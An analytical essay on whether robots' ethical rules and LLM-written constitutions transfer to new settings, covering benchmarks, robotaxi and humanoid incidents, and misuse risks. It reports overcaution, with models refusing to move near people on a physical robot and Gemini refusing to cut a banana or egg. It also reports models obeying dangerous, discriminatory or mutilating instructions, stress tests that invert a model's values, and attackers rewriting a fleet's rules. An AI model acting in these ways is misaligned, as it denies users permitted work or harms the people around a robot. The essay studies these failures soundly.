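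GenEth also partly solves the problem of two situations having the same description. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider scale. This is an advantage over a fixed list of features, but the program can detect the contradiction only after somebody has thought of both cases and entered them.

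A new event can expose a gap in an ethical program even when the domain and the kind of road stay the same. From six driving cases, the program produced a principle with five alternative clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least one point better on staying in lane, with no further conditions. Another clause sets the same test for preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver crosses the line to avoid a cyclist, and taking control would mean steering back into the lane and hitting the cyclist. Taking control satisfies the lane clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the principle ranks the two actions as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle. Adding the cyclist case would force the program to add a condition to the lane clause.

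GenEth's developers tested it with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about what should be done in various dilemmas. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 judgements, or about 88 per cent, and a majority gave the same answer as the program on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four ethicists' answers matched in 95 of 112 judgements, or about 85 per cent.

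The questions came from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to press a patient to reconsider a treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate principle for each domain from cases in that domain, and no principle was tested in another domain, so the questions did not test transfer between domains. About 60 per cent of them repeated cases from which the program had learned, which it fits by construction. The remaining eleven or so were new but came from the same four domains. In driving, the two new questions concerned a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver braking for a bale of hay, and the training cases already included speeding and a bale of hay.

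Anderson and Anderson suggest that they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. They are probably right, which shows how much of the work people do before the program starts. The ethicists read a description in English, while the program receives numbers that somebody has already assigned. The ethicists and the person who assigns the numbers will usually agree if they attend to the same features. In an unfamiliar setting it may be unclear which features matter, and this test did not require the program to identify them.

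The Andersons answer one worry about new settings by holding that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They also think a machine is less likely to operate where the treatment question arises, which drew the most disagreement. A designer who followed their advice would avoid some of the worst failures. The advice is harder to apply to a robot already at work, which would have to recognise that it faced a question on which ethicists disagree.

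### Which parts carried over

In each of these projects, the software design carried over most easily. That is weak evidence that the robots behave well, since the same design can hold bad rules as easily as good ones. The reuse is still useful in the clinical governor, which inherited a field for each rule's origin, so anyone can trace its anger rules to an addiction manual and ask whether they belong in Parkinson's care.

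Moral content mostly did not carry over to new settings. Nothing from the laws of war was used in therapy, and the advice that came from addiction treatment had to be rewritten. GenEth may be a partial exception. Some features could well recur across domains, as Ross's duties would. For example, respect for autonomy matters both to a driver whose car might take over and to a patient under pressure to accept treatment. But GenEth learned each principle separately, so its test neither supports nor refutes this.

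Only the rescue trials measured the same program before and after a change. The robot went from saving somebody in every run to doing so in 19 of 33 runs, although the arena, the robot and the task were the same. Winfield and his colleagues built the robot as a proof of principle and never said it was ready for anything else, so it would be unfair to call it a failed product. But the result is a reason not to assume that a small change in context will cause only a small drop in reliability.

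In 2019, one of the research questions for Arkin's own group was still whether the approach could adapt to different environments. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) planned to extend the military and healthcare work to robots that play games with children or help older people sort pills. In both cases the robot might have a reason to deceive somebody kindly, for example by losing a game on purpose.

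Newer systems have not moved much further beyond their first setting. The 2026 care robot has rules for only one rehabilitation centre. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested their governor for a robot arm on simulated tasks that varied in how close people were and how dangerous the work was, but always with the same kind of arm. They concede that the governor's ability to generalise to unseen contexts "remains limited".

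## Do robots guided by language models carry ethical rules over better?

Earlier ethical programs could use only the features that somebody had entered. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about allergies, hot stoves and wet floors, so it can apply a short rule to a hazard that whoever wrote the rule never thought of. This should help when a robot moves to a new setting. The newest models follow stated safety limits much more reliably than their predecessors, but there is far less evidence that they judge well where customs or priorities differ.

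### How a model writes a constitution

Most robot constitutions used to be short lists that people wrote by hand. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models to write them instead. They started with frames from videos of people and one-armed robots doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. The scenes were safe, so the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which handles both images and text, to suggest hazards to add, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. An image generator then edited the frames. The researchers compare this step to nightmares, which may help people rehearse for threats they rarely meet.

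Gemini then generated several contexts for each altered picture. For each context, it wrote good, bad and neutral instructions, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. In the merging method that worked best, a model goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if no rule already there covers it or ethically conflicts with it.

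In the last step, amending, a model invents a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations, though some may remain. For example, a robot surgeon that obeyed Asimov's ban on injuring humans could not make an incision, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm. This automates Hooker's remedy of adding the missing condition, but Dancy's worry that the conditions may never end still applies. One constitution of 128 rules grew from about 12,500 characters to about 298,000 over ten rounds of amending.

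A model checking an instruction against the finished constitution also gets a camera image and a short description of the situation. In one example, a robot chef with a customer waiting is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini classified this as a violation and suggested turning the stove off first. The rule it cited covered dealing with hazards, particularly fire and electricity, but did not mention stoves.

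### From household pictures to hospital reports

The researchers came closest to testing transfer when they took rules generated from the home and office pictures and applied them to a different source of hazards. Gemini turned reports of injuries treated at American hospitals into short scenarios with instructions to judge. In one, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline is told to forget the guard. The score is the percentage of instructions on which the model agreed with human labels:

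| Rules in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.74 | 90.61 |
| Asimov's three laws | 87.60 | 92.03 |
| "Do what's best for humanity" | 91.13 | 91.30 |
| Six rules generated from pictures | 94.67 | 93.23 |

The six generated rules did best with both models, although nobody wrote them for hospital reports. Asimov's laws made one model worse and the other better. If that difference is real, the same constitution can improve one robot and worsen another, because each model interprets the text differently.

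The injury test had only 163 human labels, so Gemini's gain of about five percentage points from the six rules comes to roughly eight answers. Asimov's laws made a difference of three or four answers for Gemini and two or three for GPT4-Turbo. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with no rules has another problem. The researchers asked the model whether an instruction violated the constitution or, when there was none, whether it was undesirable. They think the second question is more ambiguous and so puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. But their results on the whole benchmark include a one-line constitution called "You Decide", which seems to leave the judgement to the model just as the second question does. Gemini scored 76.1 per cent with that line and 83.6 per cent when asked directly whether instructions were undesirable, so the direct question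 was the easier one in that case. A change of wording can evidently move the score by more than the six rules did.

The new setting was also less new than it sounds. Gemini generated both the rules and the test scenarios, so any hazard it tends to omit could be missing from both. The scenarios are mostly about what a person should do in an ordinary kitchen, garden or school corridor, with no robot involved. The result is decent early evidence that a few general safety rules cover household accidents nobody listed in advance, but it is very little evidence about whether a constitution for a factory would suit a hospital.

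### General rules and specific ones

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent agreement, for the 128-rule constitution after ten rounds of amendment, is the average of two conditions. The score was 87.7 per cent in the normal condition and 80.9 per cent when the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey its constitution strictly. The inverted condition is artificial, but it gives some idea of how much of the moral content comes from the constitution and how much from the model.

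When a constitution is very general, most of the good behaviour comes from the model. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do, amended once, scored 88.8 per cent in the normal condition and 61.3 per cent in the inverted one, where the model's own judgement had been reversed. A constitution the length of a short novel did about as well in the normal condition and was better only in the inverted one.

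For example, a model can apply the rule "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness, so the rule works even in the inverted condition. But it only makes sense at a site with a fence, and even there it would be a bad rule if somebody outside needed help. "Do what's best for humanity" applies everywhere but gives almost no guidance, so the model has to decide what is best.

If a hotel robot and a hospital robot both behave well under the same two-line general constitution, the language model is probably the reason, so it is hard to say that the constitution has carried over to a new setting. A designer who later switches to a cheaper model changes the moral component, even though the constitution is the same word for word.

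Sermanet and colleagues suggest a compromise, a constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters. It averaged 82.3 per cent over the two conditions, only two points below the best constitution, and a hospital manager could read it in a quarter of an hour. The researchers want people to review a constitution before a robot uses it, and nobody is likely to check one of 298,000 characters carefully.

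More rules and more amending do not always help. Another set of 32 generated rules scored 79.1 per cent in the normal condition, lower than Gemini's score with no rules. Five rounds of amending raised it to 86.7 per cent, but ten rounds of amending Asimov's laws lowered their score from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent. The benchmark is large enough to make some of these differences credible, but the researchers compared 339 constitutions on it, and the best score among that many is usually slightly inflated by chance.

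### The banana and the egg

The researchers also let people try a constitution live, over a video call. A user would point a camera at a table and tell Gemini, for example, to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. Gemini correctly allowed the use of a knife on a banana. When somebody put a hand on the board instead, it flagged the instruction as breaking a rule against harming living things.

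On another occasion it objected to cutting the banana, on the grounds that a banana is fragile and the constitution protects fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing.

The banana was a plain mistake. Whoever wrote the rule about fragile items presumably meant vases and wine glasses, and bananas belong to what Hart called the penumbra. A person who knew the rule's purpose would not hesitate. Gemini had handled a banana correctly before, so the same model can apply a constitution differently to nearly the same scene.

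Sermanet and colleagues don't count the robot's refusal to crack eggs as a mistake. Some people think it is wrong to use animals for food and would want a robot to take that into account. A robot that refuses to crack eggs would be useless in most hotel kitchens but might suit a vegan household. More common sense would not settle whether the robot should refuse, because reasonable people disagree about using animals for food.

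This is one reason the researchers reject a universal constitution. They also argue that no constitution can be perfect, since nobody can foresee every situation or all the consequences of an action. They would rather generate a draft from data and have the people who will live with the robot edit it. That seems sensible, but it leaves the hard decisions to the people editing. If a clinic deletes the rule about living things so that its robot can make omelettes, it also removes the protection that rule gave the hand.

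### From recognising danger to staying within limits

The models in that study are now several generations old. The same laboratory published a harder test, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used it to test GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time.

These models were good at recognising dangers described in text, picking the most likely kind of injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, for instance whether it would remove the risk or increase it, and the best score was about 74 per cent. Their accuracy at recognising risks was also lower on short generated videos than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5, though by much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

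The drop matters because robots work from cameras. A constitution might pass every written test and still fail when a robot uses it, because the model doesn't recognise what the cameras show. Small models also did worse than large ones, and robots often need small models to react quickly.

Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 tested whether models stay within the physical limits of a particular robot. A model might be told that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in between 38.6 and 75 per cent of cases. The rule was stated in plain English, but the models couldn't reliably tell from a picture how heavy a toolbox is, or whether a lopsided object will swing out of a clamp.

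Google DeepMind's newer models have largely closed this gap, at least on its own tests. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, a family in which one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, does the reasoning and planning and another turns its plans into movement. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's review of the release, sets out the percentages from DeepMind's safety chart:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Noticing people within a metre |
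|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9 | 93.0 |

ER 1.6, released in April 2026, did by far the worst of the four models, even though it was made for robots. Two general-purpose models did much better. Anyone who had concluded from ER 1.6's results that language models cannot follow a safety rule would have been proved wrong within four months.

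Hansen and Xu also report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and let it continue only once the area was clear. Still, a score of 93 per cent means missing a nearby person in about 7 tests out of 100. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature of the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5. The supplier's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users to keep the new model out of safety-critical work.

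### What the newest benchmark leaves out

DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the July models. It tests a model that directs a robot over several steps, rather than one that answers a question about a picture. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities. The model should refuse tasks that would exceed the robot's operating limits, and trigger a protective stop if the hardware fails or a person gets too close. It should also avoid giving the movement model tasks it probably can't do, and ask a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

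Asking for help is the most promising of these for a robot in a new setting. A hotel robot that isn't sure whether it may tell a caller which room a guest is in can ask the front desk. But this only works if the model is unsure. The father in Hart's example could have taken off his hat in a synagogue without any doubt, and a robot can be just as confident when it is wrong.

The first two abilities mostly concern ordinary safety. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot, gives the robot two kinds of rules. Some depend on measurements, such as stopping when a person is too close or when the camera disconnects. Others depend on what things mean, such as "do not hand the tool blade-first". No sensor measures "blade-first", so a designer can't easily turn that rule into a threshold.

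A language model has an advantage over the hand-written programs on rules of the second kind. But nearly everyone agrees that it is bad to hand somebody a knife blade first, and a model can learn this once and apply it in very different places. The same is true of Hart's rule against killing. Good results on semantic safety are therefore evidence for the easiest kind of moral transfer.

The design of ASIMOV-2.0 adds to this limit. Five people labelled each written scenario, and Jindal and colleagues removed the scenarios on which they did not agree well enough. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model recognises danger, since a test needs right answers. But it removes many of the cases in which a robot would have to adjust to the people around it, possibly including the question of the egg.

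### A new body or a new setting

Reports that a robot model "generalises" often refer to movement. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that the smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. According to figures gmagazine cites from the model's documentation, the success rate rose during this training from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on a robot called Dexmate, and from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on the SO101, a much simpler arm.

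This impressive result has almost nothing to do with ethics. A new arm can learn to pass a cup from two hundred examples without learning that it should not hand a child a cup of hot coffee. Google DeepMind (2026) also warns that the model has a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those it was trained on, so even the motor skill carries over better to a new body than to a new task.

If a robot's movement skills carry over to new settings quickly but its judgement does not, it may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. For example, a skilful robot that misunderstands its instructions could deliver a kettle to the wrong person, while a clumsy one would drop it before getting far.

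A new robot body can also make old rules wrong. If a constitution allows the robot to lift a patient's legs with two arms, and the replacement robot has weaker motors, the rule needs changing even though the patient, the ward and the model are the same. Models are now much better at obeying a weight limit, but someone has to give them the correct limit.

### The same task on a screen and in a room

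*LEASH* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison between simulation and a physical robot. It tests safety checks for robots that take their plans from a language model, and some of its tasks involve a person near the robot. It reports that without these checks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. On a physical robot, every model tested except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving the arm.

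The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overly cautious when a person is present. That would explain the results, but each model did each task only once on a physical robot, and real camera images differ from simulated ones in many ways besides showing a real person. Whatever the cause, a designer who had tested these models only in simulation would have expected a helpful robot and got one that refused to move. Nobody was hurt, but a care robot that did this would be useless, and the failure is the same as that of the factory arm that froze whenever a nurse came within a metre.

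Models also differ from one another on the same instruction. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models control of a pair of robot arms and told them to do four unsafe things, including mutilating a human-shaped object. Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused that instruction in most trials, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

A robot told to pull the head off a doll may not always be right to refuse. A doll feels nothing, and a toy maker may need a robot to check that a toddler couldn't pull the head off. Refusing makes more sense in a home, where the doll's owner may be upset and the robot could one day mistake a person for a doll. Counting refusals doesn't show whether a model understands this difference or just reacts to anything with a face. To find out, a test would have to include the toy factory as well as the home.

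### Who is in the room

A robot's behaviour can change with the people around it, even when the task and the place stay the same. Hundt and colleagues tested language models for this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). Some models labelled people as untrustworthy when they were described as "mute" but not when they were described as "able-bodied". Models also accepted dangerous or illegal instructions, including instructions to take away somebody's mobility aid.

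A hotel might give its robot the rule "keep an eye on anyone who seems untrustworthy". This may cause no trouble for months if no guest belongs to a group the model is prejudiced against. Then a guest who does not speak checks in, and the robot follows him down the corridor. Tests with the earlier guests would not have revealed this problem. Newer models may well do better than the ones in that study, but a designer would have to check this with the groups of people the robot will actually meet.

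Customs are harder to test, because there may be no single right answer to compare with. In the Moral Machine data, for example, people in the United States and Japan differ widely in how strongly they prefer saving the larger group. If a robot with one constitution gives the same answer in both countries, it will be out of line with public opinion in at least one. If it changes its answer to suit each country, it is following local opinion, which can be wrong. A designer has to choose between these and can't do so from an agreement score alone.

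The ASIMOV tests of injury risk offer little help with this question because both versions start from American hospital reports. These reports are a good source for safety tests, since a burn does the same harm in any country, but they contain nothing about whom to greet first or when to leave a room.

### Would it help to teach reasons?

A model that has learned why a rule exists will plausibly cope better with a new setting than one that has learned only the rule. If it has learned that the factory arm freezes to avoid crushing people, it might infer that on a ward the arm should move slowly instead. Dancy and his critics could both accept this, since the rule's purpose at least indicates what the robot should look for.

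The experiments with robots give this some support. Jindal and colleagues found that models broke fewer physical limits when they had more time to reason before answering. They then trained models on examples that worked through a stated limit step by step. These models did better on safety than all the leading models of the time. This training gives a model practice in connecting a limit to what it sees, which is likely to help when the limit changes, for example from 10 kilograms to 5.

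But that is practice in applying a supplied rule, which is different from learning when the rule no longer serves its purpose. The results for constitutions don't settle this either. On the hospital reports, the six generated rules beat "do what's best for humanity" with both models, though only by a few answers. Those rules were in the prompt, so the results show how a model uses a principle it is given, and training might have a different effect.

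A proper test would train two copies of the same model on the same factory cases, one with only the verdicts and the other with the verdicts and the reasons for them. Both copies would then work in the hospital ward, where some of the factory verdicts are wrong, and nurses would judge which copy was better at avoiding those errors.

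## What harm results when a robot's rules do not fit the setting?

Nobody publishes a count of the harm that robots' moral components have done. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about people hurt by AI systems, classifies cases by date, companies involved and general type of risk. These categories do not show whether a bad moral judgement or a badly placed sensor caused the harm. Few robots with moral components have left the laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary safety rules that suited the usual situation but not the one that arose.

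None of the machines in the three incidents below had a moral component, as far as the published accounts show. The incidents are still informative because a safety rule and a moral rule can fail for the same reasons, such as a missing feature or an unexpected crowd.

### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her at almost 19 miles an hour and ran over her with a front wheel.

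The relevant rule applied after the taxi had stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision either by pulling over out of traffic or by staying where it was, depending on factors such as who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a lane blocks the road and may be hit. The software classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

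Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing from the investigators' reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. It stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against her legs, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

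Cruise's outside engineers found no hardware or software fault, so the car had done what its designers built it to do. The failure was in how the car described the situation. The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and the car's body hid her from its laser sensors, but a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The engineers accepted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

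Stranded robotaxis had blocked San Francisco streets in several well-publicised incidents. Koopman suspects that designers responded by giving more weight to keeping traffic moving, which would explain the haste to clear the lane. He has no direct evidence for this. If he is right, Cruise applied a priority suited to stalled cars in a case where somebody was under the car.

Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It also estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur for this reason once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", which was true for a company that had driven about five million miles. But at the estimated rate, a fleet that drives 100 million miles would have between one and ten such collisions on average.

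Cruise's losses are a poor measure of the harm this rule did. The company settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to the AI Incident Database. It also lost its California permits and cut 24 per cent of its workforce, but much of that followed from what it told regulators. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In the meetings with state and federal regulators, staff did not mention the dragging aloud. They relied on a video to show it, but the internet connections probably spoiled the picture. The law firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. Koopman thinks this silence did more than the crash to shut the service down.

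### The cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the street.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. It attributes the problem to a safety check, in which a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the reply. The check had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo had introduced it out of caution in its early days, when it had fewer cars.

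The cars could manage for hours and then get stuck because their requests for remote help form a queue. Suppose the remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. If 290 arrive, few cars wait long, but if 400 arrive, the queue grows by 100 every hour, and each new car waits longer than the one before while blocking the cars behind it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services in the state. The company reported no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage, then a sharp rise in requests at about 5 p.m. It suspended the service at about 5.55.

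Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving off by itself.

However, even a two-minute delay can be serious for an ambulance. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes one that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked it. Another Waymo blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city reports no injuries from these delays and says its records cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

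The backlog probably explains most of the stalled cars, but it doesn't explain all of them. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. One car can stop for many reasons, so this doesn't refute the company's account, but it is a reason not to treat it as complete.

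Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". The head of a robotics centre at George Mason University disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying "California loses power all the time." Both have a point, since power cuts are common there but a fleet of that size was new. But Waymo knew how many cars it had and how many people it employed to answer their requests for help, so it could have tested what would happen if hundreds of requests arrived in the same hour.

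Cruise's car moved off without waiting for a remote worker, and Koopman recommends a short wait after any collision. Waymo's cars, by contrast, waited for a remote worker and blocked the road. Google DeepMind's newest benchmark rewards stopping to ask for help, among other abilities. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but it depends on somebody being free to answer.

Waymo has since enabled its cars to detect when a whole district has lost power, the sort of feature designers tend to add after the event. Other unusual road conditions still cause trouble. In November 2026 California ordered the company off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

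### The robot that could not break off

In March 2026, a humanoid robot injured a boy during a stage performance at a shopping mall in Linyi, in the Chinese province of Shandong. The fullest account is in *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*, a report on disputes over rented robots in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly asked people to keep back, but curious children climbed over it to touch the four robots. One robot was in the middle of a continuous martial-arts routine when its leg struck the boy, who had crossed the cordon.

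Liu Xiaocheng, whose rental company paid for the boy's treatment, said that a robot could not interrupt its performance in time once it had received its command. In effect, the rule was to finish the routine. That is harmless if nobody is within reach, and the organisers relied on the cordon to keep people back. A cordon works well on adults, who mostly understand why it is there, but is less effective with small children who have just watched a robot perform kung fu.

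Liu is not a neutral witness, since his account blames the machine rather than its operator. His account is still plausible, because it is hard to stop a humanoid quickly. In *机器人出事故谁担责？* (胡, 2026), a news report from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD explains that ordinary machines have an emergency stop button, but a humanoid that stops suddenly may fall over. Many humanoids have no such button, and anyone running up to press one would be in danger. Cutting the power when a person gets too close is a sound rule for a machine bolted to the floor, but it carries over badly to one that has to balance.

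Similar injuries have happened elsewhere in China. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the news magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes a five-year-old girl who lost four teeth when a robot kicked her in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang. In Urumqi, a robot's spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. In Chengdu, a robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator. These cases are less relevant to the problem of rules that don't fit their setting, because the museum blamed an operator who had misjudged the safe distance, and the shows in Urumqi and Chengdu had no physical barrier. In Linyi, by contrast, the organisers had taken the usual precaution, but it wasn't enough for their audience.

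### Harm without an injury

A robot that fails to act when somebody needs it rarely appears in accident statistics. The laboratory rescue robot that wavered between two people often let both fall without touching either. The patient waiting for the ambulance in San Francisco was nowhere near the car that delayed it. Designers can easily overlook such harm because the person who suffers it may be out of range of the robot's sensors.

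Delivery robots can endanger wheelchair users by blocking kerb ramps. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot stopped on the ramp at the far kerb. The lights changed while she was still in the road, and she had to force her chair over the kerb beside the ramp. She described the incident in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, an essay for Bloomberg CityLab. The university paused its trial of the robots.

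A rule such as "wait at the kerb until the way is clear" would explain what the robot did, though that is a guess. Most pedestrians could have stepped around it, but the ramp was Ackerman's only safe way off the road, so the robot should not have stopped there. A test in which every pedestrian could walk would not have revealed the problem.

In care, a badly fitting rule may take away people's dignity. The older adults who disliked the commanding tone of Arkin's robot mediator had only watched it on video, so their reaction is evidence of offence, not lasting harm. Hundt and colleagues found discriminatory behaviour when they tested language models, and this could also humiliate people without injuring them.

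A robot can put privacy at risk when it keeps passing on information after the people around it have changed. The care robot in the rehabilitation centre informs a nurse if a diabetic patient with low glucose asks for food. The nurse already knows about the diabetes. If the patient took the robot home to a shared flat, and somebody listed a flatmate as the new contact, the same rule would disclose the diagnosis to the flatmate. The patient would still get the right snack, and the robot's log would show nothing unusual.

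People may also trust a robot too much because its maker calls it ethical. Vanderelst and Winfield ask whether ethical robots might lull us into a "false sense of security". For example, a care home that bought a robot with an "ethics module" might decide that it needed fewer staff at night, which would make the residents less safe even if the module never gave a wrong answer. Nobody seems to have documented an injury with this cause, but the Cruise crash involved a label that could mislead people in the same way. The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, and that the industry document defining it disclaims any promise about safety.

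### When somebody turns the component round

When a robot's rules do not fit the setting, the harm is accidental. Vanderelst and Winfield were more worried that people would misuse moral components that work well. The helpful, competitive and aggressive versions of their laboratory robot all relied on the same predictions of where the person was going and how she would react if the robot pointed. Information about what a person wants can therefore be used to help her, compete with her or hurt her.

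They describe three ways this could happen outside the laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer might program robots to exploit vulnerable customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, on purpose or by mistake. The most serious risk, in their view, is that a hacker might change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

Vanderelst and Winfield became more pessimistic about ethical robots over time. In the 2016 version of their paper, they still favoured such robots, as long as legislation guarded against misuse. In the version they presented in 2018, they expressed "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even under strong governance. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield writes that he used to think the benefits outweighed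 the risks but is now "not so sure".

One could object that the same is true of any capable robot. A household robot with no moral component still has to predict where Emma will step so that it can keep out of her way, and someone who wanted to trip her could use that prediction. Vanderelst and Winfield concede much of this, accepting that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics and that every robot needs governance. They still argue that explicit ethical rules concentrate control of the robot's behaviour in a few lines of code, so an attacker has less to change.

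That argument is convincing for their own robot, whose behavior depended entirely on a single score. It is less convincing for a component that can only veto actions, since deleting it would give an attacker the same robot as if the component had never been added. Explicit rules may even offer some protection. When Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini to treat good as bad, its judgments were still much better with a long constitution than with a two-line one. But an attacker who can rewrite the model's instructions can probably rewrite its constitution too.

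They recommend fixing a robot's ethics in its code, where neither users nor support engineers can reach it. This would stop a careless technician from making the rules worse, but it would also prevent useful changes, such as lowering the 26-degree limit in a damp climate or correcting a factory rule when the robot moves to a hospital. The robot would keep making the same mistakes until its manufacturer sent an update.

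## What can be done before and during a move to a new setting?

A designer who fixes a robot's ethics in its code can still give it several sets of rules and have the software choose between them depending on the setting. Dennis and colleagues built such a program, JUNO, for the smart home whose lighting weights had to change between evening and night.

### Rules that switch on and off

JUNO works in a loop. It collects true-or-false statements about the house, such as "night", "fire" or "the children are noisy". Each context has a guard formula, a logical condition that switches on only the rules for that context. JUNO starts from default values, tests every guard formula against the statements, and makes the changes attached to each formula that is true. It then works out which actions are permissible and carries one out, or does nothing if there are none.

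By default, JUNO turns on a light if it is dark. At night, a guard lowers the value of being able to see to 0, so the light stays off.

Whether a change of context matters can depend on the moral theory a robot uses. The robot JUNO can switch on a games console to quiet noisy children. A version that adds up everyone's benefits does this whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. A version based on Kant's ban on using people merely as means does it only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children will benefit from those. Designers therefore need to choose the robot's moral theory before they can settle which contexts to list.

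Two guards can also be true at once. JUNO requires any two sets of rules that could apply together to agree on every value they both change. The night rules deduct 1 point for being awake. If a designer wanted the fire rules to reward being awake, the two sets would clash, since fires can start at night. The designer would have to change the night guard to "night and no fire", so adding a context may mean editing the old ones. Dennis and colleagues leave open how a program should resolve clashes that nobody has removed in advance.

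### What a proof leaves out

Because JUNO's rules are explicit, a program called a model checker can examine every combination of guards and every order in which they might become true. Dennis and colleagues used one to prove this property for both versions:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

The property means that, at all times (□), if JUNO believes there is a fire, it will eventually (◇) try to evacuate the house. If the property had been false, the checker would have produced a sequence of events that violated it. That sequence would help a resident who had changed some values see what could go wrong.

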